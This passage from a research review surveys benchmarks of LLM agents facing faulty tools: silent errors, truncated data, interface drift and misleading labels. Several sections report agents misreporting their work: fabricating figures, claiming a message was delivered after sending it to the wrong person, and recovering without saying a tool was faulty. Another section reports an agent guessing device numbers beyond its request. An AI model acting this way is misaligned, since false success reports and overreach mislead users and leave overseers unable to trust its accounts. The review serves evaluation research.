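|---|---|
| 5% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 40% | 21.6% |

Even a 5% fault rate lowered this model's score by about 11 points. About a third of the faults were silent errors, so visible failures account for only part of the loss. The experiment also shows how much the size of the drop depends on the chosen fault rate. Chen and colleagues describe their usual rate of 40% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

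### ResiliBench and the best possible plan

An agent that fails under random faults may have chosen badly or been unlucky. One way to separate the two is to calculate how well the best possible agent would do. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR conference, takes a step towards this by using a Markov decision process to generate a sequence of tool calls that maximises the expected success rate when tools may fail. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choices in which each action leads to each possible next state with a given probability.

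The benchmark has 5,040 tasks and 30 simulated tools with a base success rate of 0.8. Errors include timeouts, failed operations and invalid inputs. Ao and colleagues model all of these as random, which can make a message misleading. If a correct call randomly returns "invalid input", the agent should retry it, but a sensible agent may change the call instead.

Each agent has ten turns, so even one that always makes the right call can run out of turns before finishing. Suppose a task needs eight successful calls, each attempt uses one turn, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent that always makes the right call will finish only 68% of the time, compared with 99% if the task needs five calls. A score of 60% could therefore be close to the maximum on one task and far below it on another.

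Ao and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, different instructions for the same tasks:

| Instructions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Task information only | 51.4% |
| Task information and a request to reason step by step | 50.8% |
| Computed plan | 62.1% |
| Computed plan with deliberate flaws | 54.3% |

The computed plan raised the average by almost 11 points. Some of that gain may come from having any plan, since the average was also slightly higher with flawed plans than with none. The results with flawed plans varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 67.7% with the computed plan to 62.2% with a flawed one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%.

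The 62.1% is the success rate of language models that were given the plan, not of the plan itself, because the models could still misread it or depart from it. To measure how far an agent falls short of the optimum, researchers would need to run the best strategy automatically, with the same failure probabilities and turn limit, and use its score as the ceiling. That strategy would have to react to errors as they occur rather than follow a fixed list of calls, because no one can know in advance which calls will need a retry.

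## Tools that return wrong, incomplete or cluttered results

If `get_order_details` returns $45.04 for Mei Davis's bottle instead of $54.04, the agent has received a silent error. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent error as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, but is plausible, follows the documented format and carries no sign of failure.

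Silent errors require a different skill from visible failures. An agent whose price lookup times out knows that it has no price and only has to decide how to get one. But when the lookup returns a wrong price without an error code, nothing prompts the agent to call the tool again, and the harness's automatic retries aren't triggered. The agent can recover only by questioning the result, and checking adds extra calls to all the runs where the result is right.

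### Wrong, stale, missing and irrelevant content

| Content | Example in the refund task | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The bottle's price is $45.04 instead of $54.04 | The payment record for the order |
| Stale | The order still says "delivered" after a clerk has processed the return | A timestamp or a newer record |
| Missing | The profile omits the customer's latest order | An order count that doesn't match the list |
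| Irrelevant | The result includes an advertisement for another bottle at $45.04 | A label such as "sponsored" |

A result with irrelevant content still contains the correct answer, so it is not strictly a silent error, but the agent has to pick out the answer.

Stale content is the hardest fault to test fairly. An old record was once true, so it looks plausible, and an agent that sees no dates has nothing to check it against. Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of their benchmark for this reason.

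*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), which audits a collection of scientific tools, points out that a minor limitation in a tool becomes more serious when an agent treats the tool's partial output as complete evidence.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found errors of this kind in commercial services. They sent four versions of a query to a service that searches for people by job level and company size:

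| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not given | 160,884 |

The service recognises `vp` but not `vice_president`, and it expects a comma in the size range. When given `vice_president`, it returned an empty list, as if no such people existed. When the size range contained a hyphen instead of a comma, it ignored the limit and returned people from companies of every size. All four responses had a success status code. The ignored limit is more dangerous than the empty list, because a long list of results looks normal.

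Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks on this kind of service, and 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. Some searched for people in information security with "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs the agent told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% it made up a figure. Two other services produced no false empty results, so these rates don't describe commercial services in general. The researchers disclose an affiliation with the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

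### The same fault with and without a warning

To measure how the lack of a warning affects agents, Zhang and colleagues replay a recorded run up to a chosen point and then give the agent one of three results: the correct value, a plausible wrong value or a visible failure. The agent then continues on its own. In one example of a wrong value, a tool labels a viewer's main interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports" because one of the football videos he watched mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. The benchmark has 167 such points from nine e-commerce workflows. The agent can still solve every task, because calling the original tool again returns the correct value.

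In October 2026, the ten models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, succeeded in 72–83% of runs when the tool returned the correct value, 51–56% when it failed openly and 28–40% when it made a silent error. The lack of a warning therefore lowered the success rate by about 21 points on average, beyond the drop caused by the failure itself. Agents noticed only 21–34% of the silent errors.

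Noticing an error did not always lead to a correct answer. When agents noticed one, they succeeded in 66% of the runs where they called the original tool again and 39% of the runs where they didn't. Some agents obtained the right value and then lost it. One reconstructed the correct timestamps for a live broadcast and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the opening period and picked the wrong comment.

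Agents noticed 34% of the errors in which a number had shifted into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of those in which a category was too broad or too narrow. With the category errors, their success rate was 18% of normal. A few errors were harmless, such as confusing average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds when both exceed a 60-second threshold. But according to a language-model judge, 87% of the wrong values would have changed the business result.

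Zhu and colleagues found an even larger difference on 400 tasks, which also include temporary and lasting failures with error messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0% when the first call to a tool returned an error and 5.8% when it returned a wrong value. Repeating the call would have fixed either fault. When the prompt warned of possible failures, Claude's score with temporary wrong values rose to 27.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rose from 6.8% to 43.3%. Both models could detect many of these errors but rarely looked for them without a warning.

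### Fabrication from partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measures how often agents admit a failure and how often they confidently give a wrong answer. In November 2026, four models fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated results. When the system denied them permission to read the data, they fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs and reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1%.

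To isolate the effect of the result's content, the researchers changed only the content and kept the tool, the timing and the duration of the fault the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise finds that whether a tool signals its failure matters more than which agent framework's prompt the model receives.

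The label "fabricated" here includes errors caused by incomplete data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but assumed that the data were complete. An instruction not to invent figures would not prevent that mistake. When the researchers added such an instruction, fabrication fell after permission errors but not after truncated results.

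The agents also rarely checked the data they received. In 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data, they repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it would have returned equally degraded data, however, so they would have needed another way to find the answer.

### False alarms and unchanged databases

A high rate of noticing errors means little if the agent also reports problems that don't exist. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured both rates on 24 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Six models treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message, 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% where the call had worked.

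Kraishan's 58.8% is well above what Zhang and colleagues found, but Kraishan counts any sign that the agent saw a problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues require the agent to identify the anomaly and act on it. The errors Kraishan introduced were probably also easier to spot. A program changed numbers by 20–60%, dropped items from lists or replaced fields, which could produce, for example, a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity.

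Wrong values seemed to do little damage in these tests. When a tool returned one, the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. But the fault changed what the agent read, not what it wrote to the database, so a scorer that checks only the database would pass an agent that files a customer's return correctly but quotes her the wrong refund.

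### ToolRobustBench

*ToolRobustBench*, from August 2026, compares altered results with perturbations at other stages of a tool call. Its main experiment uses 16 simulated tools and tasks that each need a single call. One task asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition site, and the correct result gives a distance of 9 km and a duration of 22 minutes.

The benchmark has four families of perturbation, divided into 14 subtypes:

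- **Interface:** tool names change, descriptions become vaguer, or similar tools become harder to tell apart.
- **Intent:** the user's request becomes indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory.
- **Output:** the result has a different structure, missing evidence, corrupted values or competing answers.
- **Runtime:** services become unavailable, attempts return conflicting fragments, or error messages are vague.

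Each subtype comes in light, medium and heavy versions. Seven models attempted 48 tasks in every condition, giving 15,456 records, of which 1,344 were clean runs. The average clean score across all families was 97.9%. These are the averages for each family:

| Family | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average when perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
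| Intent | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Runtime | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Output | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

Light changes to the interface, the request or the runtime lower scores by 3 points or less, but light changes to the output lower them by more than 33. With altered outputs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 56.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 31.9%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 75.0% on this family's clean tasks, which explains the lower clean average. The drop for altered outputs is therefore 50 points measured against the family's clean score.

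Missing evidence was by far the hardest subtype, with a success rate of 14.2%. Agents succeeded on 46.0% of tasks where results had a different structure, and the family's average implies about 61% for the other two subtypes combined. Without the missing-evidence tasks, the output family would average about 56%, still the lowest of the four families, so the finding that altered outputs do the most damage doesn't depend on this subtype.

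The score for restructured results is surprising, because renaming or reordering fields removes no information. The scorer might have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, but this is unlikely to explain most of the loss. In a check of records from all 14 subtypes, human annotators agreed with the scorer about task success in 89.5% of 86 comparable cases.

As in AgentNoiseBench, the comparison between families also depends on the strength of each change, which the designers set on their own scale.

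### Fragile agents or missing information

When a perturbation removes evidence, an agent may score lower because it handled the remaining evidence badly or because that evidence was not enough. *ToolRobustBench* checks its missing-evidence tasks in two ways. A human annotator judged whether the answer was still recoverable from the altered result, and the researchers counted the tasks that at least one of the seven models solved.

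| Severity | Answer at least partly recoverable, according to the annotator | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

The light tasks suggest that the models are fragile, because 25 of the 48 were not solved by any model even though the annotator found at least part of the answer in every task sampled. The heavy tasks are mostly impossible, because in 13 of the 20 sampled the altered result no longer contained any part of the answer.

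Across all three levels, the average model solves about 14 of every 100 missing-evidence tasks. In another 32, no part of the answer is available. In the remaining 54 or so, the model fails even though at least part of the answer is available. That last figure is an upper limit on fragility, because the published counts combine tasks where the full answer is recoverable with tasks where only part of it is, and the scorer gives no partial credit. The breakdown is approximate because the sample has only 60 tasks.

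The number of tasks solved by at least one model depends heavily on which models were tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to solve 21 of the 49 tasks in that column. Without it, the apparent share of solvable tasks would have been 19% instead of 34%.

An agent that correctly says the evidence is missing fails these tasks too, because the scorer accepts only the original answer. Scoring such replies as correct could change the results considerably. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that agents tend to give a number even after a warning that a result is suspect. When a short prompt allowed the reply "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The prompt had no effect when agents received no evidence of a problem.

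### When agents recover without saying so

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from ICML 2026, reports much better results. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one important tool output with missing, irrelevant or wrong evidence, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of perturbation.

The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. Depending on the perturbation, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. But in 54.8% of all judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice wrong evidence written in fluent prose.

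The design explains much of the contrast with *ToolRobustBench*. Starting from successful runs excludes questions that the model could not answer. Later calls also returned accurate results, so the agent could find the correct information as it continued its search, whereas ToolRobustBench tasks involve only one call.

However, accurate later calls are not enough for an agent to recover. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could also make accurate later calls, but their success rates still fell by about half or more. To recover, those agents had to repeat a call that seemed to have worked. HotpotQA questions, by contrast, draw on several documents, so the next search results may contradict the false evidence even if the agent suspects nothing.

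The models may also have known some of the answers already. HotpotQA's questions are based on Wikipedia, which language models see in training, while the 22-minute metro journey in ToolRobustBench exists only in a simulated tool. An agent that remembers the answer can ignore a false document without noticing that it is false. Asking the models the same questions without tools would show how often this was possible, and the questions they got wrong would better test whether they can revise their beliefs.

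There is some direct evidence that prior knowledge gives agents substantial but incomplete protection from wrong tool outputs. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before calling a tool that returned a wrong output. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how evidence from tools can correct a weak belief but can also overwrite a strong one that was right.

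If an agent recovers from a tool's error without reporting it, the user gets a correct answer, but no one learns that the tool is faulty. The next agent to use the tool may have no memory or second document to fall back on.

### When the tool is right and memory is wrong

Relying on memory is a mistake when the tool has newer or better information. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this mistake with 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that contradicts one the model has probably memorised. Another 250 tasks need no tool. In July 2026, the best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of the 750 tasks.

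Most failures came from not calling the tool at all. Seventeen of the models called it and then ignored the result in less than 6% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11.2% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.4%. Using a simpler, rule-based scorer, Soni found that the rate varied by subject. The median model among those 17 ignored 12.2% of results in finance, where it may have memorized plausible share prices, but only 0.7% in cybersecurity.

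These low rates are desirable when the tool is right, but they also suggest that most models would accept a silent error even when it contradicts what they remember. An agent that always trusts its tools would do well on ToolFailBench and badly on a test of silent errors, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

### Sponsored results and other clutter

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAGTEval, a benchmark with 300 conversations and 86 functions for tasks such as controlling devices and finding information. It covers eight complications found in real services. Four concern the documentation: special formatting rules, functions with confusingly similar names, functions that must run in a fixed order, and vague descriptions. The other four arise when a function runs: advisory notices, irrelevant content, errors that hint at a workaround, and complete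 system failures.

For four of the complications, the researchers measured how often ten models made the right call with and without each one. They kept the earlier conversation correct, so mistakes could not build up:

| Complication (results published January 2026) | Without | With | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant content | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 |
| Special formatting rules | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 |
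| Similar functions | 48.0% | 43.4% | 4.6 |
| Advisory notices | 75.3% | 73.4% | 1.9 |

The paper reports that irrelevant content reduced the score by 27.3%, a figure that comes from dividing the 12.8-point drop by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives a reduction of 21.4%.

Irrelevant content can cause a mistake some time after the agent first reads it. In one conversation, a user asked for recipes that take less than 20 minutes, and the tool returned genuine results mixed with sponsored ones. The agent correctly listed only the genuine recipes. When the user asked to see the fifth and seventh, the agent fetched two sponsored recipes instead. A benchmark that stopped after the first reply would have counted the conversation as a success.

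Advisory notices did little harm, perhaps because they are easy to tell apart from the data. A sponsored recipe, by contrast, differs from a genuine one only in its label.

### Several problems at once

The researchers also added the complications one after another over whole conversations. They report that scores fell by an average of 34.3%, and by 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they calculated these figures the same way as the 27.3%, the losses are about 26% and 39% of the original scores. The complications include difficult documentation as well as cluttered results, so the drop can't be attributed to bad data alone.

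*ToolRobustBench* tests combinations in a more controlled way, by pairing perturbations from different families and comparing each pair with the more harmful of the two alone. At medium severity, the average success rate was 44.8% for the pairs and 62.1% for the more harmful perturbation alone. At heavy severity, the rates were 20.0% and 29.2%. The largest extra losses came from adding competing answers to the result when the tools were already hard to tell apart or the request was contradictory. A few pairs scored higher than the more harmful perturbation alone. With 16 tasks for each model and pair, some of these differences could be due to chance. The averages also exclude pairs on which nearly every run failed, so they describe only a selected set.

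### Claiming success on a different task

Agents in WildAGTEval sometimes changed a request they could not complete. One user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged him. The message tool returned an error indicating that retrieval was limited to recent history, which suggested that a smaller request would work. The agent instead looked up the user's contacts, sent a message to John Hill because he was first in the list, and reported that the message had been delivered. In another conversation, the agent could not find the user's bedroom television because of a system failure, so it tried device numbers 4, 3 and 2 in turn, which could have started a film on somebody else's screen.

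The tool had reported an error in both cases, so the failures were visible to the agent. The message to John Hill was a silent error for the user, because the agent hid the failure by claiming success. *Beyond Perfect APIs* describes such distortions as occasional and gives example transcripts, but does not estimate how often they occur. A scorer that compares the agent's calls with the correct ones would catch the wrong recipient, but one that reads only the final reply could miss it.

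## Tool names, descriptions and formats that change or mislead

If a tool's name, description or parameters are wrong or unclear, the agent can make a bad call even when the tool works and its data are correct.

### Contract drift and ambiguous tools

Contract drift means a tool no longer matches its documentation, so updating the documentation fixes the mismatch. A set of tools can also be ambiguous from the start, when every description is accurate but the agent cannot tell which tool to use.

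Of the two examples of drift in the refund task, a renamed parameter is easier for the agent to recover from, because the call fails and the error message may give the new name. If the shop switches its prices from dollars to cents, the agent gets no error message and has to notice that the price is absurd.

Suppose the shop and its warehouse each offer a tool named `get_order_details`, one for prices and one for parcels. Both descriptions are accurate, so the problem is ambiguity. Even an agent that reads them carefully can't specify which tool it wants, because a call contains only a name and arguments, and both tools take an order number. The harness has to distinguish them, for example by adding the service's name to each tool's name. *When Simulation Lies* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report in which OpenAI's software for building agents hung when two MCP servers offered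 tools with the same name.

Real services change in similar ways. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reviewed 11 published changes to the payment service Stripe and the note-taking app Notion. Six affected documentation or parameters. For example, Stripe renamed a settlement-timing parameter in July 2025. Three added or merged neighbouring tools, and two were larger redesigns. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of change is.

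Some documentation is wrong even when nothing has changed recently. Zhou and colleagues cite a log-search tool whose description gives "1h ago" as a default time, although the tool accepts only forms such as "-1h". They also cite τ-bench, which describes `search_onestop_flight` as a search for direct flights, even though the benchmark's designers wrote the tools and descriptions together.

A change in default settings can be more dangerous than a new name, because the old call still works. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a request that gives only a new code repository's name creates a public repository in version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server and a private one in version 1.4. If an agent writes its call for version 1.4 and the provider has gone back to version 1.3, the agent could expose private code without seeing an error. Stating `private: true` in the call avoids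 the problem.

A tool's answers can also change while its documentation stays correct. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed the same calls to MCP tools over 77 days and counted seven tools whose answers drifted. One was a weather forecast tool, whose answers are expected to change, and another only appeared to drift because someone had renamed a folder on the test machine.

Even accurate updates can cause problems for an agent that relies on memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's stored examples of successful calls become invalid when a service changes its interface, and that few systems check for this. Models also remember old interfaces from training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which 25–38% of the library calls that models wrote were deprecated. That study concerns writing code, however, and an agent that calls tools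 usually receives their current descriptions.

### Altered names in RoTBench

An early test of misleading names came from Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*. They took 105 requests and 568 tools and altered the names of tools or parameters, leaving the descriptions to explain what each one did. The table shows how often GPT models and three university students chose the right tool:

| Change to names | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Students |
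|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Misspelt | 59.0% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Reversed or replaced with random letters | 69.5% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Shuffled, or extra parameters added | 56.2% | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Changes to both tools and parameters | 53.3% | 58.1% | 85.7% |

The students' scores are good evidence that nearly all the tasks remained solvable. GPT-4 lost 20 points when names were shuffled or parameters were added, while the students lost 3. A shuffled name is harder to ignore than a random one because it points to the wrong tool.

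GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 both did worse with misspelt tool names than with reversed or random ones. They tended to correct the spelling, for example by calling `predict_age` when the tool's name was `predOict_aTge`. Such corrections caused 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in choosing tools with misspelt names, and 29% of GPT-4's. Ye and colleagues were right to reject these calls, since no tool had the corrected name, but they scored only one call. In practice, an "unknown tool" message would give the agent a chance to copy the name exactly.

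They also trained a model, RoTLLaMA, on tasks with altered names. Its scores for choosing tools varied by 12 points across the five conditions, compared with 26 points for GPT-4 (from 58.1% to 84.3%). But according to *TL-Training* (2024), a later model, TL-CodeLLaMA-2, matched or beat RoTLLaMA in every condition without training on altered names. Better general training in tool use may therefore help as much as training on altered names.

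### Reworded requests and strict scoring

In 2025, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded requests on BFCL and added similar tools to its tool sets. According to Zhou and colleagues, performance fell by 13–19%, and many errors came from parameter values that did not match the expected ones. Such a mismatch is not always a real mistake, because a correct value can be written in a different form.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a program that repairs calls after a tool's interface changes, and examined 13 calls from three models that still failed after repair. In 11, the only problem was formatting or phrasing, such as "the office" instead of "Office", or a date with the year included. Before any repair, one of the three models, Mistral-Small-3.2, scored higher with the changed tools (77.7%) than with the original ones (74.0%), mostly because the scorer had rejected some of its answers with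 the original tools over formatting.

They also measured each kind of change separately, using Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks based on conversations:

| Change (results published October 2026) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Outdated examples or promotional wording in the description | 1.3 |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 0.7 |
| One similar tool added | 4.7 |
| All three | 5.0 |

With 300 tasks, drops of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. The result for renamed parameters is also little evidence about contract drift, because the model saw the new names. It suggests that a model can follow up-to-date documentation, but a model with outdated documentation would have to discover the new name from an error. Of the faults in this test, only the outdated examples created a mismatch, and the correct names were still in the parameter list.

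Fewer tests include an actual mismatch. Tian and colleagues' benchmark includes specification drift, and Princeton's robustness tests rename fields in tool results.

### AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 and later revised, covers both runtime errors and changes to the text around a tool. It has 199 tasks from five earlier benchmarks, including BFCL and RoTBench. In each single-turn task, an agent normally makes one call or a small set of calls. Programs score the calls without a language model as a judge.

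The researchers created 22 types of perturbation and tested 21 models. Averaging the published results gives these drops:

| Perturbation | Types | Average drop (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewording | 4 | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 6 | 15.0 | −1.0 to 20.0 |
| Misleading cost or speed labels | 6 | 40.8 | 31.8 to 50.9 |
| Runtime errors | 6 | 29.3 | 17.4 to 57.7 |

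Typos had a larger effect than the small average for wording suggests. Typos in the user's request lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, while rewording the descriptions of tools or parameters never lowered them by more than 5. Adding duplicate tools with new but similar names lowered scores by 3.5 to 12.6 points, a range that includes Chattopadhyay and colleagues' result for one added tool.

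The clean score covers all 199 tasks, but the label tests leave out the 51 from the ToolEyes benchmark. Part of the drop in label scores could come from this different mix of tasks.

Zhou and colleagues link every type of perturbation to a GitHub bug report or a published study. They reread the reports and replaced two that did not match the perturbation they were meant to support. Documented faults are a stronger basis than invented ones, but a bug report shows only that a fault can happen, not how often. The researchers also acknowledge that no single report exactly matches four of the types. The two types that cause the largest losses, both of which use abbreviated tool names, are among these four.

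### Which tool is correct when labels mislead

In the label tests, the agent must choose between two versions of a tool. Often the user also asks for the cheapest or quickest option. The wrong tool may have a name ending in `_Budget` or `_Fast`, while its description lists a higher cost. In other tests, the wrong tool has a neutral ending, such as `_1`, or the correct tool has an abbreviated name.

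| Label test | Average accuracy, 21 models | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Wrong tool's name suggests low cost or high speed | 30.6% | 58.8% |
| Wrong tool has a neutral name | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| Correct tool has an abbreviated name | 11.1% | 10.8% |

Without the abbreviated names, the average drop across models would be about 31 points instead of 41. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model tested, it would be 13 points instead of 33. Misleading labels would still be a serious problem for most of the models, but a much smaller one for o4-mini.

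One published example shows why the abbreviated names need separate treatment. A user asks, "What is the capital of Brazil?" In the clean task, the correct call is `country_info.capital(country="Brazil")`. The perturbation adds a tool named `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct answer. A model that makes the original call scores 0, even though that call still fits the question.

A sensible person would probably make the original call too, because the user has not asked for a cheap or quick answer and `country_info.capital` is the clearer name. Zhou and colleagues attribute the model's choice to "name bias" and say that only the description identifies the abbreviated tool. But the example omits both descriptions, so readers have no reason to prefer that tool.

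The tests that mention cost or speed are easier to defend. If a user asks for the cheapest option and the tool ending in `_Budget` costs more, a careful person would read the descriptions and choose the other one. The design of these tests is still not entirely clear, because in the paper's list of perturbations the correct tool has the misleading description.

A human baseline like RoTBench's would help settle which choices are reasonable, but AgentRobustBench doesn't have one. Its scores are also suspicious because no model exceeds 22% on either abbreviated test, whatever its size or training. Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same sign, tasks that nearly every agent fails, when they searched τ-bench for wrong answer keys.

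### One forced error and one turn to recover

In the runtime tests, the harness replaces the result of the model's first call with an error message. The model then gets one more turn, the only one that is scored. It gets full credit for making the correct call again and none for stopping or asking the user for help.

| Error | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Result the harness cannot read | 14 |
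| Timeout | 15 |
| Server error | 23 |
| Result does not match the documented format | 30 |
| Rate limit | 43 |
| Invalid or expired login | 49 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between error types as small compared with those between models, but these averages differ by up to 35 points. The scoring rule explains at least part of the pattern. When an agent gets an invalid-login error, it can reasonably tell the user, and repeating the call with the same login would normally fail. But the benchmark rewards the repeated call, so an agent can lose points for acting on the error message, as in Xu and Wu's tests.

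The format error is the closest of the six to contract drift, but it tests a different skill. The agent sees a message that the result has extra or missing fields, and the scorer again rewards repeating the original call. If a service had really changed its format, repeating the call would return the same mismatch, and the agent would need to interpret the new fields.

Putting an error in every first call gives each model the same test. The resulting 29.3-point drop is the loss when every task includes an error, not the loss to expect in ordinary use. If one in 20 of these tasks included such an error, the expected drop would be about 1.5 points (29.3 × 0.05).

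A recurring error is also harder to overcome than a single one. In a repeat of the timeout test with one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 47.7% with a single timeout to 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times.

### The effect of model size

Larger models did not consistently lose fewer points. LoopTool-32B lost 51 points to misleading labels and 40 to runtime errors, while its 8-billion-parameter version lost 43 and 30. Qwen3-32B lost fewer points than Qwen3-8B to misleading labels but more to runtime errors.

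The larger models still had higher absolute scores. LoopTool-32B averaged 50.8% across all perturbations, compared with 47.6% for the smaller version, and Qwen3-32B scored 52.4%, compared with 44.8% for Qwen3-8B. The larger models lost more in some tests partly because their scores without perturbations were higher.

These results cover a narrow range of models, so they don't show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would lose. All the open models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking switched off. Each clean score also has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so small differences between models mean little.

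### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust using domain randomisation, a method from robotics. A robot that trains in many varied simulations is less likely to meet something entirely new in the real world. Their method, ToolRL-DR, applies this idea to tool descriptions and requests.

The researchers started from ToolRL, an existing method for training models to use tools. A model attempts each task several times, earns rewards for the right format, tool and parameters, and becomes more likely to repeat its better attempts. The researchers kept this procedure but replaced the clean training tasks with 3,905 perturbed ones. The perturbations included duplicate tools, misleading labels and changes to wording, but no runtime errors.

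| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Clean | Misleading labels | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ToolRL training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| ToolRL on clean tasks | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| ToolRL on perturbed tasks | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 23.1 points after perturbed training, compared with 31.5 points after clean training, even though the perturbed training included no such errors. Perturbed training did not lower clean accuracy, but the drop from duplicate tools stayed about the same.

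The result is less striking when compared with the original model, whose drop before any ToolRL training was 23.7 points, almost the same as after perturbed training. Clean training had made the model worse at handling runtime errors, so much of the 27% comes from avoiding that decline. After perturbed training, the model was still 4 points more accurate under runtime errors than the original.

The researchers think the model learned to be more persistent. Among 1,194 tests with runtime errors, failures without a second call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures from a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. More than 40% of the total gain came from rate limits and login errors, where the scoring favours retrying. An agent that retries in the same way could issue a second refund if its first request had already gone through.

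Another experiment found that some robustness carried over from one kind of perturbation to another. Training only on wording changes and duplicate tools raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading labels in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

### Real and simulated updates

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how tools change between releases, using 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate group of hosted servers, checked weekly, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in three months.

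Old server versions often no longer run, so the researchers simulated most of the updates. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 servers using 11 kinds of change based on real releases, such as adding a tool or revising a description. The rewrites had to keep the original functions working. Agents then attempted 201 tasks, and DeepSeek-Chat rated from 1 to 10 how well they completed each one.

| Model (results published July 2026) | Original servers | After five rounds of changes |
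|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 |

The three strongest models started with nearly equal ratings, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 5%, while the other two lost about 14%. In a separate analysis, adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools or parameters had little effect. This fits the earlier evidence that having more tools to choose from makes the right one harder to find. But Claude Opus 4.5 chose which changes to make, so differences between the servers could explain some of the pattern.

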